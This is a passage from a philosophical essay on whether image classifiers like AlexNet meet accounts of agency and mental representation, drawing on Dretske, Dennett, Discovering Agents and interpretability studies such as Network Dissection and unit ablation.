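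Frances Egan's criticism is more serious. She agrees that the things Shea describes are real and that they explain how organisms succeed. But she argues that the explanation is complete once it mentions the internal state, the outside condition and the correlation between them. She calls the further claim that the state represents the condition a gloss, meaning a convenient shorthand. On her view, AlexNet's "panda" pattern leads to the right answer because it correlates with pandas, and calling it a representation of a panda adds nothing essential to that explanation.

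Shea replies that Egan has conceded everything he needs. He thinks that if correct states explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, only the label "representation" remains in dispute. Egan denies that the disagreement is verbal, because on her view content explains nothing. Shea's reply is fairly persuasive if the question is whether AlexNet has states that can go wrong, since Egan disputes none of the facts about success and failure. But Dretske needed content itself to help explain behaviour, and Egan's criticism would rule that out for frogs as well as for AlexNet.

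### Whether arguments about language models carry over

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a related case for large language models, which learn from text. Their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* first appeared as a preprint in April 2023, according to their post on The Brains Blog. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these models' internal representations have intrinsic content as well as content that depends on interpreters and social conventions. They also argue that a model can have intrinsic content without a body or any extra sensory or motor contact with the world.

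If, as some argue, a system can represent things without having a body, AlexNet's lack of one doesn't prevent it from representing. A classifier is arguably an easier case than a language model, because light from an actual panda helped to produce each photograph of a panda, whereas a language model gets most of its information about pandas from what people have written. A classifier's internal states are therefore connected to pandas by a causal chain that need not pass through anyone's thoughts about them, at least until someone adds a label.

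The argument doesn't carry over completely to AlexNet, though. It relies on explaining representation by informational relations, and even if accounts of this kind don't require a body, AlexNet may not meet their other requirements. AlexNet's patterns have the right kind of correlation, but whether they also have the right kind of function depends on the question Shea's account raised about correction by labels. A language model that gets feedback on whether its answers succeed might meet the function requirement more easily than a classifier that sees only correct labels.

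### What follows for agency

If AlexNet's states represent nothing, then no thought governs its outputs, so those outputs can't be actions in Dretske's sense. It seems his followers could then avoid Butlin's counterexample by agreeing that AlexNet meets the three conditions but denying that it acts.

But they can't do this and keep Dretske's theory of representation, because the three conditions describe the process that, on his theory, turns an indicator into a representation. Ramsey used the firing pin to object to Dretske's theory long before AlexNet existed. If his objection shows that AlexNet's "panda" pattern is only a relay, it shows the same about the visual state that makes a bird peck at red pellets, as far as the three conditions describe that state. The bird would then need some further capacity, such as an internal map that it uses to find food, for its pecking to count as action.

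The objection that AlexNet's content is borrowed doesn't apply to the bird, because nobody labels the bird's pellets or reads its pecks. A follower of Dretske who wants to exclude AlexNet and keep the bird would do better to rely on that objection, and to argue that correction by labels can't give a state a function of its own. Butlin doesn't need to take a side, because the instrumental view doesn't mention representation. It would exclude AlexNet even if the network's "panda" pattern represented pandas, and it would still count DQN as an agent if DQN's internal states were only relays.

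## What accounts of agency without a learning condition say about AlexNet

Dretske and Butlin make learning a condition of agency, which excludes thermostats and plants such as the scarlet gilia. Other philosophers and computer scientists define an agent by how it behaves or how it is organised, whether or not it has learned anything. If AlexNet also fails their tests, the case against its agency does not depend on Butlin's definition.

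### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from its physical make-up, and in the design stance, from what its makers designed it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given those. On this approach, a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand it.

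Someone who knows nothing about AlexNet's weights can predict its answer to a new photograph of a panda by assuming that AlexNet wants to label pictures correctly. She will predict "panda", and such predictions would be right more often than not. But she would make the same prediction from the design stance, by assuming that engineers built AlexNet to label pictures.

Saying that AlexNet wants to label pictures correctly would add something if it helped predict what AlexNet does when labelling is difficult. Someone who wants a beer and finds the fridge empty may go to the shop, but AlexNet does nothing to get a better picture when the one it has is blurred. The supposed desire doesn't predict its mistakes either. If AlexNet labels a panda as a bear, one can say afterwards that it "believed" the panda was a bear, but that answer could have been predicted only from the function AlexNet computes.

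Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. The paper describes a system either as a device, by stating which output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by stating the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives an observer's probability that the system is an agent, based only on its behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with the path of an object in a toy grid world.

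Describing a system by its goal is attractive when that is much shorter than describing its behaviour. The brevity of "it labels pictures correctly", compared with a list of AlexNet's 60 million parameters, supports AlexNet's agency less than it might seem to. Stating the goal in full requires giving the correct label for each picture, which is already a mapping from inputs to outputs. DQN's goal of getting the highest score it can doesn't specify which move to make on a given screen. The moves can be worked out from the goal and the way the game works, so the goal does more to explain them.

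Some researchers set aside the question of which systems are really agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends studying simple systems such as thermostats as if they were agents, even if they lack some important property, as sceptics claim. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent. It also questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. On this approach, AlexNet can be described as an agent that wants correct labels. That description is compatible with Butlin's view because it doesn't imply that AlexNet has anything a thermostat lacks.

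### Whether AlexNet would adapt

A test based only on actual behaviour can count something as an agent by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its rule for choosing actions if those actions had different effects.

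The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will go left.

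The formal test treats an output as a decision if there is some later result, such as getting the cheese, that meets two requirements:

1. The system's rule for choosing the output changes when an experimenter changes how that result comes about, even if the result has no further effects.
2. The rule stops responding to such changes if the output no longer has any effects.

A trained AlexNet fails this test because its weights no longer change. If someone rewired the zoo's gate so that "panda" closed it instead of opening it, AlexNet would still output "panda". Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a finished thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. They also say that a learned reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent after training. So the test does not support Butlin's distinction between a trained AlexNet and a trained DQN.

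The verdict changes if the system includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because designers who knew about the strange heater would have built a different thermostat. They also count the training process of a reinforcement learner. By the same reasoning, AlexNet together with its training program seems to count as an agent, if the output is the decision and the loss is the result. If the program began to treat "teapot" as the correct label for pandas, training would produce a network that labeled pandas "teapot". If the loss no longer depended on the outputs, there would be no error signal, and changing the correct label would make no difference.

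Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, the actor-critic system. One part, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action, and another part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose an action. They classify the critic as an agent in its own right, although its objective of matching its prediction to the actual reward resembles AlexNet's task of matching a label. The critic does have more influence than AlexNet, because its predictions affect which action the actor takes and therefore which reward arrives.

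AlexNet passes only if its loss counts as part of the world. In the training program described earlier, which supplies easy pictures after wrong answers, the new mix of pictures would change the weights somewhat, but the same pictures would change them in the same way if they arrived regardless of AlexNet's answers. So under the second requirement, AlexNet does not adapt in order to get easy pictures. If a causal model included the next picture but left out the loss, probably nothing in AlexNet would count as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable is a decision depends on which other variables the model includes.

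The apparent conflict with Butlin arises because he requires more for agency. AlexNet's training adapts its answers to how they are scored, which can be enough for Kenton and colleagues. Butlin also requires sensitivity to what the answers lead to, which AlexNet's training lacks. *Discovering Agents* aims to help researchers analyse the incentives of AI systems, so it makes sense to include the scoring in its analysis.

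### Whether AlexNet maintains itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set a test that AlexNet fails much more clearly. They work in a tradition that traces agency to the way living things keep themselves going, and they give three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient:

1. **Individuality:** the system defines its own boundary, as a cell does by producing its membrane.
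2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
3. **Normativity:** the system regulates this interaction according to norms of its own.

Several cases show why Barandiaran and colleagues require all three conditions. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body but follow no norm, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the result meets the kitten's needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. The second condition does not require the agent to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements, and they count this as action because the bird modulates how the wind affects it.

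AlexNet doesn't meet the first condition in *Defining Agency*, that an agent must be an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes in which each depends on others and would run down without them. AlexNet's weights can sit on a disk for years without any process maintaining them, and people decide whether the training program counts as part of the system. The paper quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an artefact's identity is "accorded" to it by others.

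AlexNet also seems to fail the other two conditions. It turns pictures into probabilities but does not regulate which pictures it receives. Its answers can be wrong, but only by a standard people set, and a wrong answer doesn't threaten anything AlexNet needs in order to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an observer's judgement about whether behaviour is adequate does not give a system norms of its own.

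This account agrees with Butlin about AlexNet but not about DQN or bacteria. DQN comes closer than AlexNet to meeting the second condition, because its moves change the screen, but a high score does not help keep DQN in existence. A bacterium counts as an agent even if it has never learned anything. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, since they think networks of habits or social processes might also sustain themselves. An artificial system could therefore qualify in principle, but it would have to be organised very differently from AlexNet or DQN.

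### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues start from these conditions, which they divide into four, and argue that each requires a choice by whoever applies it. The choices together make up a frame of reference:

- **Boundary.** One could draw AlexNet's boundary around the whole network, around its last few layers, or around the network and its training program.
- **Source of action.** Following Kenton and colleagues, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
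- **Goal.** Any system with outputs fits some goal. Even a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may call adaptive. Another may call it non-adaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input.

A trained AlexNet responds differently to pandas and teapots but always responds the same way to the same picture. Whether it adapts depends on whether adapting means responding differently to different inputs or changing how it responds to the same input.

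Some answers may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a principle for choosing one. A frame in which rocks have goals explains nothing about rocks that physics doesn't. Butlin could defend his frame in the same way, because it picks out systems whose outputs can be explained by the later results of those outputs. Abel and colleagues' argument is so far only philosophical, since they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

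### AlexNet on Dung's five dimensions

Dung measures agency along five dimensions rather than giving a single verdict, and most of the dimensions have a minimal and a more demanding level. Learning matters to two of them, autonomy and planning, but a system can be an agent without learning.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. AlexNet probably doesn't meet the minimal level because, like a pocket calculator, it has no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. Dung treats language models more generously, however, which leaves some doubt. AlexNet certainly doesn't meet the higher level, which requires calculating the value of possible outcomes.

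A system has minimal autonomy if it can start its own activity. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks this because it runs only when given a prompt. AlexNet likewise runs only when given a picture. High autonomy also requires a system to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. AlexNet meets this requirement quite well, since training shaped almost everything it can do, but it doesn't have high autonomy because it lacks minimal autonomy.

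Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. AlexNet only supplies information, so it lacks efficacy unless someone attaches a device such as the motor on the zoo's gate. It also lacks minimal planning, which is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. The fifth dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. AlexNet can't reflect on reasons, and it has no beliefs in Dung's sense, because its internal states don't combine freely with one another or with separate motivational states.

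Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness has no agency on the other dimensions either. AlexNet is therefore either not an agent or an agent only in the weakest way on one dimension. That would put it below a bacterium, which has minimal goals, moves by itself and affects its surroundings. On this account, DQN has more agency overall than AlexNet whether or not AlexNet has a goal, because DQN scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on planning.

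### Coherence in a system with one task

People often have conflicting goals. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants food but also wants the respect of friends, and so doesn't gorge at a buffet. If this person kept switching which goal they favoured, each action would undo the last. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that prevent too much of this, by keeping their representations consistent and trading off their goals in a fairly stable way.

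The intentional stance automatically requires coherence, because an observer can attribute goals only if the behaviour forms a reasonably coherent pattern. Accounts based on real internal representations do not, since each state could have its content separately and the states could conflict. Shea therefore proposes adding coherence mechanisms to these accounts as a further dimension of agency. The need for these mechanisms grows as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

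AlexNet never undermines its own aims, but only because its answers have no effect on one another. It therefore meets the demand for coherent behaviour trivially, as a rock does. Within a single answer, it has something like a coherence mechanism, because softmax makes its probabilities add up to 1, so it can't give both "panda" and "bear" a probability of 0.9. But if AlexNet calls an animal a panda in one photograph and a bear in the next, nothing in the network compares the two answers. It has almost none of the mechanisms that Shea has in mind. This is weak evidence against its agency, because a system with one task and no means of interfering with itself has little need for such mechanisms.

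The middle column of the table below gives the authors' own verdicts on other systems. The last column applies their tests to AlexNet.

| Test | Authors' own verdicts | Application to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intentional stance help? | People find it helpful for animals and less so for planets | No more than the design stance |
| Would the system adapt if its outputs had different effects? | Finished thermostat: no. Thermostat with its creation process: yes | Trained network: no. Network with its training: yes, if the loss counts as an effect |
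| Does it maintain itself and act by its own norms? | Bacterium swimming towards food: yes. Gas in a container: no | No |
| Is it an agent in the chosen frame? | Thermostat: depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| How does it score on the five dimensions? | Pocket calculator: no goals | No agency, or minimal goal-directedness alone |
| Does it have coherence mechanisms? | Humans have them but are still often incoherent | Almost none, and little need for them |

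### Agency and moral status

Whether something is an agent may also affect how people should treat it. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think agency could be enough without sentience. Dung doesn't commit himself to this view, but he uses his dimensions of agency to ask what kind would be enough.

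He argues that minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any moral status that rests on agency, because a system that neither prefers nor avoids anything has no interests to respect. It isn't sufficient, because a system can seek out certain states even if they don't matter to it in a morally relevant sense. Planning adds interests in the longer-term future, which might bear on whether it is wrong to destroy the system. The most promising candidate basis for such status is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, which is part of the highest level of intentionality.

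*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Robert Long and colleagues, also sets a higher standard than minimal agency. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Shea takes robust agency to mean having real internal representations of certain kinds and calculating with them in various ways. The report does not claim that any system definitely has moral status. It recommends that companies assess their systems for consciousness and robust agency, and it warns against mistakenly harming systems that matter morally or caring for systems that don't.

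A test that counts AlexNet as an agent would make the second error likely if people used it as a guide to moral status. It is hard to say what would count as treating AlexNet badly. Difficult pictures raise its error rate, but it has no preference for easy ones, and its training would not lead it to seek them out. If matching labels were enough for moral status, every spam filter would have it too. Even when Kenton and colleagues' test counts a classifier and its training as an agent, it can still be useful for studying incentives, because it was never meant to identify interests. A test that excludes AlexNet can also be a poor guide to moral status. Barandiaran and colleagues' test excludes it but admits bacteria, whose minimal goals are not enough for moral status on Dung's account.

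## What AlexNet's internal states indicate, and whether that explains its outputs

Whether AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions is partly an empirical question. Butlin assumes that one of its states correlates with pandas, and that training linked this state to the output "panda" because of that correlation, but showing either requires evidence about that particular network. Researchers have measured what units in AlexNet and similar networks respond to, and how switching those units off changes the outputs. Their results make Butlin's assumptions more plausible, but often leave open what a state indicates. A state that leads to the output "panda" might indicate the animal, its black and white fur or the bamboo behind it.

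### Matching units to concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units in AlexNet and other networks respond to things that people have words for. They gathered pictures in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit in the convolutional layers, they found the activity level it exceeds at only 0.5% of places in the pictures. They then scored each unit against 1,197 concepts. The score is the area where the unit exceeds that level and the concept is marked, divided by the total area where at least one of these is true. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04.

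This is a low threshold. Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 1,000 pixels across all the pictures, dogs cover 4,000, and the overlap is 250. The score is 250 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 250), or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though three quarters of its strongest responses fall on something else. Dretske's strict definition of indication requires a response that guarantees a dog, and this unit's responses are nowhere near that reliable. Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold would change the number of detectors but not how networks compare.

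People also judged the results for a copy of AlexNet trained to recognise kinds of place, such as kitchens and coasts. Raters saw the 15 pictures that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people who had studied the units earlier, and others from the automatic method.

| Convolutional layer | Units with a human description that raters accepted | Of those units, share whose automatic label raters accepted |
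|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

In the fifth layer, the automatic method therefore found an acceptable label for roughly 138 of the 256 units, or 54%. The AlexNet in Butlin's argument learned to recognise objects, and Bau and colleagues found fewer detectors for high-level concepts in it than in the other version. In both versions, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. The study did not cover the fully connected layers, where the "panda" pattern would be, so the main evidence for that pattern is still AlexNet's accuracy.

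A match between a unit and a concept could be a coincidence, since each unit has 1,197 chances to match something. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the fifth layer of the place-recognising network with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures keep all the information in the layer, so a network adjusted to undo the mixing would give the same answers. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original units did, so chance can't explain most of the original matches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up study, also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than chance would predict.

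The same experiment shows that a network can classify just as well without units that match concepts. Dretske's first condition requires only a type of internal state, which could be a pattern spread over many units. Neuroscientists often find such patterns in brains. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, describes cells in the prefrontal cortex that each respond to several features of a task at once, so researchers have to look for information in the activity of the whole population. He argues that these population patterns can carry content even though no separate part of the brain has its own content. If he is right, AlexNet can have a state that indicates pandas without having a panda unit.

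But looking for patterns across many units creates more opportunities for coincidence. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues showed mathematically in 2026 that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activity and any property of interest grows with the size of the model. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared. Landau and Keren suggest that recent work on the mechanisms inside networks could help, because it examines which parts of a model act on which others to carry out a task.

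### Removing units

A unit that correlates with a feature might have no effect on the output. Researchers test for an effect by setting the unit's activity to zero and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* with VGG-16, which is similar in design to AlexNet but deeper. They had trained it to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene.

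For each kind of scene, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer were ranked by how much accuracy the network lost without them in telling that scene from all others, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
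| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units for ski resorts reduced accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0%. So a small group of units has a large and specific effect on each answer, at least in this network.

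The training data did not label any of the objects that these units detect. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the labels named only places, such as runways and hangars, which don't always contain aeroplanes. When Bau and colleagues used this unit alone to pick out aeroplanes among ImageNet pictures, it scored 85.6%, where guessing would score 50%. A state can therefore come to track something unlabelled because doing so helps the network predict the labels it was trained on.

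Measuring only overall accuracy can hide effects like these. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that units that respond selectively to one category mattered no more to a network's overall performance than other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy for each category separately. Removing one unit did not usually cause a large drop in overall accuracy, but it significantly reduced accuracy for some categories. The two results are compatible because a unit that matters only for pandas can have little effect on a score averaged over 1,000 categories.

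Removing units one at a time can also miss a unit's effect when another unit can compensate for it. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, described in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing either of two particular units only slightly harmed its recognition of sixes. Removing both made the network misclassify a large share of them, so the two units may do the same job.

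Even a perfect removal experiment would show only what a unit does now. In Dretske's terms, it would identify a triggering cause, while his third condition is about the structuring cause, the reason training built the link. If someone copied AlexNet's weights into a second network by hand, removing the same units would have the same effects in both, even though the second had learned nothing.

Testing the third condition requires changing the training and seeing whether the link still forms. In the earlier example, there are three equally common categories, and a selective unit has an activity of 0.6 for pandas only. With correct labels, each panda picture raises the unit's weight to "panda" by 0.4. If someone shuffled the labels, only a third of the panda pictures would be labelled "panda". Each of those would raise the weight by 0.4, and each of the others would lower it by 0.2, so the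 changes would cancel out. The unit would still respond to pandas, but it would gain no influence over the output because its activity would no longer correlate with the label. This is good evidence that the third condition holds when the labels are correct, but it doesn't show that the unit indicates pandas, because a unit that responded to anything that usually comes with pandas would have gained influence in the same way.

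### Huskies in the snow

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They took the features from an existing network and trained only the step from those features to the two answers. The classifier called a husky in the snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. When they worked out which parts of a picture had most influenced the answer, they found the snow, not the animal.

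An experiment tested whether seeing which parts of the pictures mattered to the classification would help people spot a bad classifier. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier at first and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. Afterward, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

To apply Dretske's theory, one has to decide which correlation led training to recruit the state that produces the answer "wolf", since in the training pictures that state correlated perfectly with both snow and wolves. The comparison with the rat in the box suggests that the state indicates snow. The light came with food, but no one concludes that the rat's brain state represents food. Similarly, the classifier's state responded to snow, and snow came with the label "wolf". Training would not have connected that state to "wolf" if the wolves had stood on grass, and would have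 connected it to "husky" if huskies had stood in all the snowy pictures.

On this account, when the classifier labels a husky in the snow a wolf, its internal state correctly indicates that there is snow in the picture, and only the output is wrong.

In Rupert's example of the milking stool, the brain state represents a cow because fetching the stool succeeds only with cows. The person sometimes fetched it for a horse and failed, so success separated cows from horses. Nothing in the classifier's training separated wolves from snow, so the example doesn't support the interpretation that its state indicates wolves, even though the answer "wolf" is correct only for wolves. We would also expect both of the classifier's mistakes if the state indicates snow, but neither if it indicates wolves.

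Knowing what AlexNet's internal states track can help to explain its outputs and predict its mistakes. If its "panda" pattern turned out to track bamboo, one could expect it to answer "panda" for a photo of bamboo with no panda in it, and it would be wrong to explain a correct answer by saying that AlexNet had recognised a panda.

However, the wolf classifier still meets Dretske's three conditions. It has a state that correlates with snow, it learned to answer "wolf" in that state, and it learned this partly because of the correlation. The bird also relies on a shortcut when it pecks at red things, because redness is only a sign of food. A defender of Dretske therefore can't exclude AlexNet just by showing that it uses the wrong features. Which features it uses affects what its states represent, if they represent anything, but not whether the conditions hold.

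### Texture and features people can't see

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) looked for similar shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet. For *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture*, they made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape about 96% of the time for people, 43% for AlexNet and 22% for ResNet-50, a later network. This suggests that the state that leads to "elephant" in these networks responds to wrinkled grey skin at least as much as to trunks and ears.

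Tom Burgert and colleagues dispute the 2019 result in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased towards Texture* (2025). They argue that pictures with conflicting cues force a network to choose between them, which doesn't measure how much it relies on either. When they suppressed one kind of feature at a time, they found that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the form of the whole animal. The 2019 result is therefore less secure than its frequent repetition suggests, although neither study implies that the networks recognise whole animals as people do.

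The relevant feature may also be one that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to pictures so that a network would misclassify them. A picture of a dog might look unchanged to a person while the network classified it as a cat. The researchers then labelled every altered picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the new network did much better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the invisible changes must have contained features that help to distinguish cats from dogs.

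Dretske's first condition allows for features like these because it doesn't require people to have noticed them or named them. Many birds see ultraviolet light, and a bird that learned to peck at an ultraviolet mark would still be acting. But if AlexNet's "panda" pattern depends partly on such features, no English word gives its exact content, and "panda" is at best an approximation.

### The disjunction problem

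Even if AlexNet's pattern does respond to something about the animal, it is hard to say exactly what the pattern indicates. Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty for any theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. In Landau and Keren's example, a dog causes a certain brain state, but so do the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. If a horse in poor light also causes the state, the theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or horse in poor light". Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

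AlexNet's pattern could represent at least four things: a panda, a picture of a panda, something that labellers call a panda, or black and white fur. All four apply to most photographs of pandas, but only some apply in unusual cases. The table shows whether the pattern would be correct under each interpretation if it occurred in four such cases.

| Input | Panda | Picture of a panda | What labellers call a panda | Black and white fur |
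|---|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic computer drawing of a panda | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A toy panda that labellers call a panda | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A brown panda that labellers call a bear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A badger that labellers call a badger | No | No | No | Yes |

The training feedback gives some support to the third candidate. Each error signal depended on the image's label, even if the label misdescribed what was in the picture. If labellers called every brown panda a bear, training would teach AlexNet to do the same. Occasional random mistakes would have much less effect. If labellers called a random 10% of panda pictures "bear" in the three-category example, the average push on the selective unit's weight to "panda" would fall only from 0.40 to 0.34.

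But it doesn't follow that the pattern represents labellers or their habits. The rat's state represents the light, not the experimenter's policy on food. Similarly, the labellers' practice explains why training grouped certain pictures together, but the pattern could represent whatever those pictures have in common, which may not correspond exactly to real pandas. The pattern could also represent pictures of pandas rather than the animals, because AlexNet received only pictures and nothing in its training distinguished the animal from its image.

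AlexNet's training may not settle what the pattern means. If no toy panda appeared among the training pictures, perhaps the pattern means "panda" and toys trigger it only by mistake. Lecture notes from the University of Houston describe an objection to this kind of answer, using the example of a creature that learned to produce a certain state in the presence of mice. If a shrew would also have triggered the state during learning, then the state indicated "mouse or shrew" all along, even though no shrew happened to come by. A toy panda would probably have triggered AlexNet's pattern during training, so by the same reasoning the pattern indicated "panda or toy panda."

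Dretske's "Misrepresentation" offers another way to narrow the choice. According to Slater's *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), Dretske considered an animal whose internal state first responds to a bright light and, after conditioning, also to a tone. No single stimulus accompanies the state throughout the animal's life, but if the light and the tone are both signs of danger, danger does. Dretske concluded that the state's function is to indicate the danger, not the light or the tone.

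Slater objects that Dretske's argument relies on an ambiguity about whether a state's triggers must actually have changed or only be able to change. The weaker requirement seems wrong, because it implies that a state with only one trigger throughout an animal's life could not have the function of indicating that trigger, simply because the animal could learn. Under the stronger one, being able to learn is not enough to rule out that function. AlexNet meets the stronger requirement, because training kept changing which arrangements of pixels excited each unit. This is a reason to deny that the pattern represents a particular arrangement of pixels. But pandas, pictures of pandas and the label "panda" went together throughout training, so Dretske's argument doesn't show which of them the pattern represents.

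### Whether learning responds to indication

Slater also doubts that learning depends on indication. On Dretske's strict definition, a tone indicates a shock if the tone never occurs without a shock. She cites an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla with two groups of rats. For both groups, the tone never came without a shock, so it indicated a shock equally well. One group also received shocks without the tone. These rats got more shocks overall, but the tone did not later stop them from pressing a bar, which showed they had not learned to fear it. The rats' learning depended on whether a shock was more likely with the tone than without it, a comparison that Dretske's definition leaves out.

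AlexNet's learning rule has the same feature. Suppose there are 100 pictures each of pandas, bears and dogs, and the network still gives each category a probability of 1/3.

| Unit, with an activity of 0.6 whenever it responds | Probability of a panda when the unit is active | Total push on its weight to "panda" |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to 10 pandas and nothing else | 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Responds to 90 pandas and 30 other animals | 0.75 | 90 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.2 = 30 |

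Only the first unit indicates pandas in the strict sense, but training increases the second unit's weight more than seven times as much as the first's. Training increases the weights of units that help to tell pandas from other animals, whether or not those units guarantee that a panda is present.

Butlin's version of the conditions can accept this, because it requires only correlation and both units are correlated with pandas. Dretske's account of content faces a greater difficulty, because it needs indication to be objective, and Slater argues that the looser notion of a reliable sign isn't. She imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to press the neighbours' doorbells. As more pigeons learn the trick, a ring becomes a less reliable sign of a visitor, but no particular number of pigeons stops it from being a sign. Someone desperate for a visitor will put up with more false alarms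 than someone who isn't. The threshold of 0.04 in *Network Dissection* is a similar choice. The correlation is objective, but how strong it has to be to count as indication depends on what people want to use it for.

Dretske could reply that animals learn to respond only to real signs. Slater calls such a creature a Perfect Learner and says that real animals are nothing like it. They learn to avoid harmless foods because the taste was unfamiliar, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone. The wolf classifier is also an imperfect learner, since snow is a poor sign of wolves outside its 20 training pictures. Slater later argued in *Discrimination Without Indication* (1994) that an animal can learn to tell two situations apart and respond differently to them without having a state that reliably indicates either.

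This objection is strong against the claim that learning always produces representations with definite content. It is weaker against the claim that AlexNet meets the three conditions, because even an imperfect learner can exploit a correlation that holds in its training pictures. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, similarly argues that Dretske's overall project of combining correlation and function to produce representation fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

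### Buckner's forward-looking theory

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that the two notions of indication present Dretske with a dilemma. If indication has to be perfect during learning, a state's content is fairly definite, but the theory can't count the errors that real learners make as mistakes. Allowing imperfect indication makes such mistakes possible, but then the state is correlated with too many things. For example, a state that makes a bird snap at flies is correlated to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which are correlated with getting food.

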